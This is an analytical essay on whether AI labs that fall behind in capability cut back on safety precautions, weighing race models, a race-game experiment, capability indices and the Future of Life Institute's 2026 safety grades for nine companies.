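# Does Falling Behind Make AI Labs Reckless? Confounds and Ways to Test the Claim

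## The claim that trailing AI labs take more risks

In debates about AI safety, a "lab" is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and they try to match or beat each other's releases within months. Before releasing a model, a lab can test whether it would help somebody make a weapon or break into computer systems, invite outsiders to test it as well, build in safeguards against misuse, or hold the model back. These precautions take time and staff that could go into the next model. The claim is that falling behind causes labs to cut back on them.

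People who believe this can point out that the leading labs have received the highest safety grades. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, seven outside experts graded the safety practices of nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which make the most capable public models, had the highest overall scores. Meta came fourth with 1.32. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, failed with 0.65. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure that ties the results of its danger tests to the decision to release. The same three companies led the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), with a "substantial gap" between them and a next tier that included xAI and Meta.

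The changes in the grades fit the pattern less neatly, though. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, although both companies were behind the leaders. Some of this movement may be due to which companies answered the institute's survey. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta was the only American company that had not answered it. The next time, Meta answered and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

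### The five American labs

At the end of 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic remain the three leading AI labs. Google DeepMind began in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014, merged it with its Brain team in 2023, and now competes through its Gemini models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the present commercial race. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021.

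xAI came late. Musk founded it in 2023 and folded it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. It then went by the name SpaceXAI, and in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). Most people still say xAI. Its distance from the front varies a good deal: in August 2026 its Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one index of capability, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026), about five weeks after OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to the public.

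Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run an AI research group since 2013, before OpenAI existed. It began competing in language models in early 2023 with Llama. In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1, one of three releases that Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks covered in *AISN #77* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Meta remains behind the leading three labs. Being behind is different from having entered late, since Meta trails despite its long history in the field, and xAI, a newcomer, had nearly caught up for at least a few weeks.

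Those few weeks matter for matching labs' grades with their positions, because the evidence for the 2026 grades stops at June 3, before Grok 4.6 came out. At the start of December, the Future of Life Institute still listed those grades as its latest, so its panel has not yet graded xAI as a lab close to the front.

### What exactly the claim is

A lab is trailing when some rival has a more capable best model at the same date. By this definition, every lab but one is trailing at any moment, including two of the three with the best grades. Google DeepMind and xAI differ in how far behind they are, which is called the gap here. The claim only makes sense as a claim about gaps, namely that labs take less care the further behind they are.

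Here, "reckless" means taking less precaution than the hazard of one's own model calls for. A lab that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing is secretive, which is a separate fault from recklessness. A lab whose model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon can reasonably spend less effort testing for that risk.

A related claim, with better-known defenders, is that competition makes every lab less careful, including the leaders. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, holds this view. According to Kulp, he attributes the poor grades of 2025 to a lack of regulation, which leaves companies with an incentive to release products before their competitors do. Supporting evidence includes the 2026 reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came near certain danger thresholds. Axios' *Labs are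 begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. But pressure that affects all labs equally would lower all their grades together, so it cannot explain why xAI's grade is a quarter of Anthropic's. Explaining that gap requires either a position effect, meaning the change in a lab's precautions that would follow if only its position changed, or some other difference between the labs.

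### Why it matters beyond the labs

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese labs' shortage of computing power to those controls and to limited capital. If falling behind makes developers careless, a country held back by such a policy would still build powerful AI, somewhat later and with fewer precautions, which the policy's supporters may not have considered. If xAI and Meta score badly because of who runs them or what they sell, their record gives no reason to expect this. Labs serve as evidence because they are the developers outsiders can observe, but the larger question is whether anyone left behind, including a state, would cut corners.

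Nobody appears to have published that argument in full, from the record of trailing labs to the conduct of a state under export controls, but various people have made parts of it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put the claim in their title and draw advice for AI policy from it, but they observed participants playing a game in pairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and that a country may face the same trade-off if it thinks others are not taking comparable measures. This parallel is not evidence that the behaviour of companies predicts the behaviour of countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is concerned with states from the start. It takes up a suggestion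 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival, which they compare to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red".

The claim is also harder to extend from labs to states than it looks. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model to work out when a lagging state would deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In the model, the state does so if the rivals are highly hostile and it is fairly close to the leader. If it is far behind, or the hostility is only moderate, it waits unless it catches up. On this model, export controls that set the lagging state back far enough could make it *less* likely to deploy unsafely. The slogan "those who fall behind cut corners" would then be a poor guide to export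 policy, even if it were true of xAI.

### The causal question

Testing whether xAI's position in June 2026 made it less careful means comparing what it did with what it would have done had it been ahead, with the same owner, staff and laws. The difference is the position effect. Nobody can observe what xAI would have done in the lead, because it was not ahead.

What people do instead is compare xAI and Meta with the leaders. The leading three have an average safety grade of 2.32 and the other two an average of 0.99, a difference of 1.33 points. That difference always splits into two parts:

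observed difference = position effect on the trailing labs + difference that would have been there anyway

Position accounts for the whole 1.33-point gap if Meta and xAI would have averaged 2.32 as leaders, and for none of it if they would still have averaged 0.99. If they would have averaged 1.5, position accounts for about 0.5 points and something else accounts for about 0.8. The grades are the same in all three cases, so no one can tell from them alone which is true.

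The second part of the sum can arise in several ways. One is through a *confounder*, which influences both a lab's position and its precautions, and so links the two without either causing the other. For example, a founder who dismisses catastrophic risk from AI might see no reason to hire safety staff, and his views could put off some of the researchers he needs to build a leading model. His lab would then be both behind and careless, but it would have been careless even if it were ahead.

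*Selection* is a pattern produced by who enters, stays in or is counted in a group. Say two labs, one careful and one careless, fall a year behind. The careful lab gives up on frontier models and turns to narrower products, while the careless one carries on. Of the two, an index of frontier labs now includes only the careless one, so trailing labs look reckless even though neither lab became less careful.

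In *reverse causation*, a lab's caution or carelessness changes its position. As a small example, Hiscott and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what the model could do. Ranking labs by their public models in that period would have placed OpenAI too low because of a precaution. Cases like this make careful labs look as if they are behind, which hides any tendency of trailing labs to take more risks. Carelessness can instead create or exaggerate the appearance of that tendency, for instance when a scandal drives away a lab's customers and engineers.

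A *mediator*, by contrast, is part of the effect itself, a step through which a lab's position changes its precautions. If a lab that is four months behind cuts its testing from six weeks to two to catch up, the shortened test is the mediator. An analyst who tried to be fair by comparing only labs with equally long test periods would remove this effect of falling behind from the comparison.

In a causal diagram of the claim, arrows run from founders' attitudes and from resources (money, chips, staff) to both a lab's position in the race and its precautions. Another arrow runs from attitudes to resources, since investors and researchers choose whom to back partly by what the founders believe. The disputed arrow runs from position to precautions. Without it, the leading labs could still have the best grades for precautions, because attitudes and resources affect both position and precautions.

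A lab's position may affect its precautions, and its precautions affect its later position. To avoid a loop, the causal diagram needs a separate box for each variable at each date, with arrows running only forward in time. The money a lab had before it fell behind is a confounder, so a fair comparison should hold it fixed. The money it lost *because* it fell behind, as investors moved to the leader, is a mediator, and holding that fixed would hide part of the effect. To account for selection, the diagram also needs a box for whether a lab is still counted as a frontier lab, with arrows into it from position and precautions. A study that includes only frontier labs may find a link between position and precautions even if neither affects the other.

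A cross-lab comparison, one that sets different labs side by side at a single date, picks up all these routes at once. The Index covers nine companies, five of them American, which is far too few to adjust for every arrow by statistics. A test has to find comparisons in which some of the arrows are missing to begin with. In order, its steps are:

1. Ask what being behind does to behaviour when nothing else differs, using models of races and experiments with people.
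2. Measure the gap and the recklessness of each lab, and keep recklessness apart from secrecy and from having a weak model.
3. Check for selection: who enters the race late, and who stays in it after falling behind.
4. Check for reverse causation, in both directions.
5. Go through the likeliest confounders, which are governance, money, products and law, and work out which way each one bends the comparison.
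6. Compare a lab with itself at dates when its position differed. This within-lab comparison keeps the founders, and much else, roughly the same.
7. Look for position shocks, events that move a lab's relative position for reasons unrelated to its own caution, such as a rival's surprise release. Look also at companies that lead with one product and trail with another.
8. Read what labs' own policies, and the people who have worked there, say about the influence of rivals.
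9. Judge how much of the pattern a position effect explains, and whether any of it carries over to states.

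## What being behind does when nothing else differs

xAI and Anthropic differ in owners, staff and money as well as in position. Competitors in a mathematical model or a game need not. Researchers can give them the same aims and the same costs and let them differ only in how far along they are. Such work cannot establish how real labs behave, but it can show why a trailing competitor would cut corners and how large a gap would make it do so.

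### A race between strong and weak teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so giving up 0.3 of safety helps a team as much as gaining 0.3 of capability. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the danger, because the other teams never finish an AI.

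Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. Here e is "enmity". When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. With n teams in the race, a team of capability x chooses

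s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. So the weak teams are the ones that skimp. Carelessness costs a team something only if it wins. A strong team will probably win and have to live with whatever it has built. A weak team will probably lose, so dropping some precautions costs it little and improves its chances.

Things change if everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

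s = Δ / e

again with a ceiling of 1. To overtake, the runner-up would have to go below the leader's safety level by slightly more than Δ, which would leave it with an AI that works with a probability of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e. The leader picks the highest safety level that does not tempt the runner-up, so a close rival makes it careless and a distant one leaves it free to be careful.

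Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 0.9 and an enmity of 1. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number, so the leader chooses 0.75 and the laggard 0.45. The leader wins by a score of 0.75 to 0.45, and the chance of a disaster is 25%. If the capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, which is 0.6, and the chance of a disaster is 40%. If the laggard improves to 1.3, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, it would be zero. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities up to 2, the formulas give a 33% chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

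In the private case, position has no effect on how careful a team is, even though the trailing team in every pair is the less careful one, just as xAI and Meta have lower safety grades than the leaders. If the rival's capability in the example drops from 1.5 to 0.5, the team with 0.9 is now in front but still chooses 0.45, because it never knew its rival's capability. It is careless because its own capability is low, from which it infers that it will probably lose. Anyone comparing labs could therefore mistake the effect of low capability for the effect of being behind. In the public case, position does have an effect, but the careless team is a leader with a rival close behind.

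AI labs are somewhere between the two cases, since they can test each other's released models but have to guess what rivals are developing.

### When a laggard gambles

In both versions of that race, the less capable team always loses, so it never endangers anyone. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models rival states, the laggard has a real chance of winning. Each of two players has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may move up a level with time. In every period, a player can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe.

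A laggard at the bottom level has no weaker version to deploy, so it must either use its best technology at full risk or wait. In one of the paper's illustrations, each deployment of the best available version carries an 11% chance of disaster, while deploying the version one level down carries a 1% chance. A laggard that catches up can get the same performance as before at 1% risk instead of 11%, which is why catching up can make it more careful.

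Whether a laggard gambles depends on how much it minds losing and how good its chances are. Count a disaster as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of e, which is less than 1. In a simplified version of the choice, the laggard will certainly lose unless it deploys now, and if it deploys it has a probability p of winning and d of causing a disaster. Gambling is then the better choice if

e × (p + d) > d

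With a 10% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of winning, the laggard gambles if e is above 0.33. If it is further behind and has only a 5% chance of winning, e must be above 0.67. At a 1% chance, e must be above 0.91, so the laggard gives up unless it considers losing almost as bad as the disaster. The full model also lets the laggard catch up and the leader take risks, but its condition has the same form. Enmity multiplied by the strength of the laggard's technology must exceed a threshold.

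Under intense rivalry, recklessness therefore rises as a lab falls behind, peaks some way behind the leader, and then declines. Under moderate rivalry, the danger rises when the laggard catches up. The popular claim that labs take less care the further behind they are would be right for only part of the range. A study that fitted a straight line through labs at all distances from the leader could find no slope, even if some of them were being reckless.

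Stafford and colleagues get the same results when an accident mainly harms the player that caused it, and when more than two players race. Both extensions make the model fit AI companies better, but it is harder to say what e would be for a company. A state may see a rival's victory as a threat to its survival, whereas a company that loses the race can often still make money from weaker models, so the intense rivalry the model requires may be rarer among labs.

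The leader may also respond to a reckless laggard by deploying sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Both labs would then take fewer precautions because one fell behind, so comparing the laggard with the leader would understate the damage.

In another model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a trailing lab can hurry without being reckless. Two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and the danger depends only on how far the *more* capable firm is above that threshold. In one equilibrium, the firm behind always develops at full speed until it draws level, and the leader decides when to pause for safety. The follower's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by other developers' AI models, is zero until it catches up.

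The leader's willingness to wait depends on what the follower will do once it has caught up. In a numerical example, the leader starts exactly on the safety threshold with the follower a little behind. If the follower will slow down once it catches up, the leader does best to let it catch up. If the follower will keep racing, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by holding back for a while, so it races.

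The assumption that a trailing model adds no danger is strong, because a somewhat weaker model without safeguards can help a criminal whom the leader's model would refuse. The assumption is most reasonable for dangers that come from capability alone and least reasonable for misuse, where a trailing lab's missing precautions matter from the day it releases the model.

A lack of money could produce the same pattern as being behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The danger depends on how many firms there are and how much each can spend. When there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work. A lab with less money than its rivals might therefore be behind and also neglect safety.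 In that case, catching up would not make it safer unless it also got more money.

### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play a race game in pairs, with each player acting as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

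At the end of the race, only winners risked losing everything. Their chance of losing it was the share of their moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of earning nothing from the race. In the 90% group, two players could expect 59 units each if both always chose Safe, and 6.8 each if both always chose Unsafe. Players in that group still chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

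Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But players chose Unsafe equally often at 60% and 90%, and taste for risk did not predict Unsafe play. Only the 10% group, which the researchers added later, behaved differently, choosing Unsafe 64% of the time.

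The result in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after the planned tests had failed. Such results are more likely to be flukes, because some of the many possible patterns will turn up by chance. The analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on.

It uses logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice (the probability of choosing Unsafe divided by the probability of choosing Safe). The coefficient for each step ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), which gives an odds ratio of e^(−0.296), or 0.74. Each step ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, and each step behind with 34% higher odds. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means 43% of the time when one step ahead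 and 57% when one step behind. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.56 to just under 1, where 1 would mean no effect.

That estimate comes from a regression that controls for each player's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not significant by the usual standard. In a different type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, it is −0.286 (p = 0.064). The three estimates are close, so the direction of the effect does not depend on which regression is used, but none of them is strong evidence.

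They also describe only rounds that follow a Safe move by both players. If a player has just played Unsafe, the regression adds an interaction term of +0.466 to the effect of position, which changes it from −0.296 to +0.170, so being ahead now goes with more Unsafe play. Adding up the coefficients for each of the four situations gives the following.

| Moves in the previous round | Effect of each step ahead (log-odds) | Odds ratio for Unsafe |
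|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

Players who had just been careful were more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind they were, while those who had just played Unsafe were more likely to repeat it the further ahead they were. Perhaps the first group was trying to catch up and the second was trying to extend their lead, but their choices alone don't establish their motives.

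The average effect of position depends on how often each situation arose. Only about 42% of all choices were Safe, so both players chose Safe in at most about 42% of rounds, and probably fewer. A regression with a single effect of position across all situations gives a positive coefficient, +0.106 without the first-round choice and +0.065 with it, though neither is significant at the 5% level. Averaged over the whole game, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe. The paper's title fits the first row of the table far better than it fits the game as a whole.

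The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than position did. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. One Unsafe move against a Safe one opens a gap of half a step, which by the coefficient in the first row would multiply the laggard's odds by only 1.16. The researchers also built a simplified model in which players either always make the same choice or copy the rival's last move. The model reproduces the broad differences between the risk groups even though no player in it reacts to distance. Copying is a form of competitive pressure, but it makes leaders and laggards alike careless, so it fits better with the view that racing lowers everyone's standards than with the view that trailing labs are the problem.

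### Why the winners had played Unsafe more often

In the raw data, players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. Yet the winners had chosen Unsafe more often than the losers. A five-round race between two imaginary players shows how both can be true.

Ann opens with Unsafe and Bob with Safe, so Ann leads by half a step. In the second round they swap moves and draw level. The third and fourth rounds repeat the first and second. In the fifth, Ann again plays Unsafe and Bob Safe, and Ann wins by 6.5 steps to 6. The player who is behind always plays Unsafe and the player who is ahead always plays Safe, yet Ann, the winner, plays Unsafe in three rounds and Bob in only two.

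The rules guarantee this, because both players have the same number of rounds and can gain ground only by playing Unsafe when the other plays Safe. An outright winner must therefore have played Unsafe more often than the loser, whatever effect being behind had on either of them. Someone who saw only the final standings and each player's total of Unsafe moves would conclude that success makes people reckless.

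Like the game's standings, a ranking of AI labs with their safety grades reflects both how a lab's position affects its care and how its care affects its position. If carelessness helps labs get ahead, as it helps players in this game, that effect cannot explain why the leading labs have the best grades.

The same rules make the position coefficient hard to trust. A player's lead is always half a step for each Unsafe move they have made beyond their rival's total. Cautious players therefore fall behind and then stay cautious, which makes being behind look safer than it is. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this difference in temperament, and doing so moved the coefficient from −0.238 to −0.296. Since one choice is a rough measure of temperament, the true effect could be larger still.

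Retaliation biases the estimate in the other direction. A player whose rival has repeatedly played Unsafe will be behind, and may play Unsafe in retaliation rather than because of the gap. The regression controls for the rival's latest move but not the earlier ones. With biases in both directions and no way to tell which is larger, the data cannot show that being behind caused anything. Fernández Domingos and Han also write that the coefficients are not estimates of a causal effect.

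### Putting players behind by lottery

A small change to the game would fix this. Before the first round, the computer could give a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start and tell both players that the choice was random. Players left behind would then be no more cautious by temperament, on average, than those in front, and neither player would have done anything to provoke the other. Any difference in their first choices beyond what chance would produce would be an effect of position. The head start should consist of steps, with no money attached, so that the players differ only in position.

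Only that first choice gives a clean comparison, because from the second round on, positions again depend on how people have played. To get more than one clean choice from each player, the computer could occasionally hold a random draw during the race that might give one side a "breakthrough". The researchers could then compare players just after a draw that changed their position with players just after a draw that changed nothing.

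The −0.296 coefficient implies that 57% would choose Unsafe when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. If the effect is that large, an experiment with about 180 pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The existing study analysed 172 pairs, so the experiment would need similar resources.

The lottery should also vary the size of the head start, because Stafford and colleagues predict that risk-taking rises and then falls as the gap grows. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who always plays Unsafe closes a one-step gap in two rounds, a three-step gap in six, and a six-step gap in twelve, but only about one game in five lasts twelve rounds. If people gamble when they have a fair chance of catching up and give up when they don't, they should choose Unsafe more often at three steps behind than at six. If being further behind simply makes people more reckless, they should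 choose Unsafe most often at six.

A second change would be to have half of the pairs play under a rule that exposes both players to the setback, instead of only the winner. Exempting losers gives anyone who expects to lose a reason to play Unsafe, which earns more each round. When the maximum risk is 90%, players even gain by staying half a step behind on purpose. The weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model skimp on safety for much the same reason. A real lab in third place has no such exemption, because its released model can harm people and bring lawsuits wherever the lab ranks. If players who are behind choose Unsafe more often only when losers are exempt, the effect comes from the exemption and should not carry over to labs.

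Even a clear result would be about individuals playing for a few pounds. A company that falls behind may also lose investors and engineers and come under pressure from its board. A lottery between strangers leaves out all of these mediators, so the effect on a real lab could be larger than in the game, or smaller if the board or the safety staff can stop a manager who wants to gamble.

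## Measuring how far behind and how careless a lab is

AI labs have no common measure of the gap between them, unlike players in a race game, who can both see how many steps apart they are. Several organisations publish scales of capability, but these differ on which labs are behind, including whether xAI was behind in the spring of 2026. Care is even harder to measure, because much of what a lab does to prevent harm happens out of sight.

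### How far behind a lab is

The scale that best fits the definition of trailing comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI. A single test, or benchmark, stops being useful once the best models score close to 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Every model gets a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

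expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope, α, is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

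At the end of March 2026, OpenAI's best model had an ECI of 158.6 and xAI's best had 152.1. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, the formula gives expected scores of 94% and 80%. On WeirdML, which is just as difficult but has a slope of 0.08, the expected scores are 74% and 63%. The same 6.5-point gap in ECI can therefore look larger or smaller depending on the test.

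A gap in points can be converted to months by dividing it by the rate at which the top score rises. Since September 2024, the highest ECI score of any model has risen by about 14 points a year, so a lab 6.5 points behind is about five and a half months behind. Another method is to find when a leading lab first reached the trailing lab's score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed xAI's score of 152.1 on November 18, 2025, which puts xAI four and a half months behind at the end of March. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, though at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months.

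The conversion from points to months also fails if the leaders speed up, so points are safer for comparing labs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, the closest Google had been to the front since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the old rate, a model that scored 166 would then have been seven months behind, although it had been near the top the month before.

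The scores are estimates. The 90% range is 149.3 to 154.1 for Grok 4.20, xAI's best model in March, and 153.3 to 156.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The range for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro starts at 156.1. xAI was therefore almost certainly behind OpenAI, but its distance from Anthropic is less certain because their ranges overlap slightly. Scores also change when Epoch adds results or revises its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one such revision. Meta's Muse Spark scores 152.6 in one of Epoch's datasets and 155.1 in another, a difference equivalent to two months of progress. Comparisons between labs should therefore take all scores from the same version.

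Google DeepMind, whose models the ECI scores, funded the paper behind the index, and some DeepMind safety researchers helped write it. Epoch owns the index, which uses only benchmark scores and no information about who made a model or when.

### The same labs on another scale

On the website Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. By the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 22-point lead wins 53% of the time, and one with a 79-point lead wins 61%. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives each lab's best rating in March 2026. The table lists these ratings beside the ECI.

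| Lab | Arena rating, March 2026 | Best ECI score by March 31 | Months behind on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 155.0 | 3.1 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 152.1 | 5.5 |
| Google | 1,494 | 154.6 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 158.6 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 149.4 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 146.5 | 10.4 |
| Meta | 1,335 | 133.0 | 21.9 |

On Arena, xAI was second, just behind Anthropic, and OpenAI was fourth. On the ECI, OpenAI was first and xAI fourth. The difference matters because xAI is the main example for the claim about trailing labs. If Arena is the better measure, the American lab with the worst safety grade was close to the front when it earned that grade, which counts against the claim. If the ECI is better, xAI was behind all three labs with the best grades, which fits the claim.

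The indices continued to give different results into the summer. iClarified reported that Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a third index in August. On the ECI, however, Grok 4.6 scored 156.2, compared with 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. By Epoch's estimate, xAI was still more than five months behind at that point.

The ECI has some advantages over Arena here. Arena users vote for answers they like, and most everyday questions do not require the abilities that make a model dangerous. A lab can also tune a model to win votes. A study by Singh and others, cited by Stanford HAI, found that training on Arena-style data improves results on Arena-style tests, so a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed. If labs that are behind do this more than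 labs that are ahead, Arena understates how far behind they are.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ because the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A gap in Arena ratings translates into a chance of winning a vote, but it is unclear whether the step from 150 to 155 on the ECI is as large as the step from 155 to 160. A finding should therefore rest more on the order of the labs than on the exact distances between them.

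Repeating an analysis on several scales is good practice. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers misrepresent what AI can do by testing outdated models, found that its main results pointed in the same direction on the ECI and on Arena. The comparison of labs is less robust, as the correlations further down show.

Overall scores also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI overall and in mathematics but lost to it in software engineering. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with about four months overall. A lab's precautions against hacking should arguably be compared with its position in cybersecurity rather than its overall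 position.

How far behind a lab is also depends on the date of measurement. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. A lagging lab's position can change even faster. At the end of March 2026, Meta's best model on the ECI was Llama 4 Maverick, which was about a year old and 22 months behind. Muse Spark, released on April 8, cut the gap to about five months. A safety grade from that summer covers decisions Meta made both when it was far behind and when it was much closer.

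None of these scales measures a lab's commercial standing, meaning its customers, revenue and investor confidence. Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more to users as the best models become harder to tell apart. Managers who see customers leaving may rush a release even if their model tops every benchmark, while those with a weak model may feel no hurry if their customers can't easily switch. The theory behind the claim is about pressure, which a capability score measures only roughly, but outsiders can calculate the score for every lab on any date.

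### How careful a lab is

The safety grades are a panel's judgments. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected the evidence, which covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The indicators range from concrete ones, such as whether a lab pays outsiders for finding flaws, to broad ones, such as whether it has a credible strategy for controlling AI that surpasses people. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire that the institute sent to the companies.

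Each of the seven reviewers then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains equally, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten information sharing indicators.

The table shows each lab's summer 2026 grade and its distance from OpenAI, which led the ECI on June 3, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

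| Lab | Safety grade | Answered the questionnaire | Months behind on the ECI, June 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | yes | 3.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | yes | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | yes | 6.1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | yes | 7.8 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | yes | 9.3 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | no | 7.0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | no | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | no | 10.7 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | no | 16.5 |

The grades do fall as the gap grows, but very unevenly. Google DeepMind was six months behind OpenAI and scored 0.27 points lower. xAI was only two months further behind and scored another 1.36 points lower. If position caused that drop, its effect would have to set in very suddenly. Meta's grade was twice xAI's, although their ECI scores were only half a point apart, so something other than capability must account for most of the difference in their grades.

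The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much the panel disagreed. A difference of 0.01, like the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, is meaningless, and it is unclear how large a difference has to be to matter.

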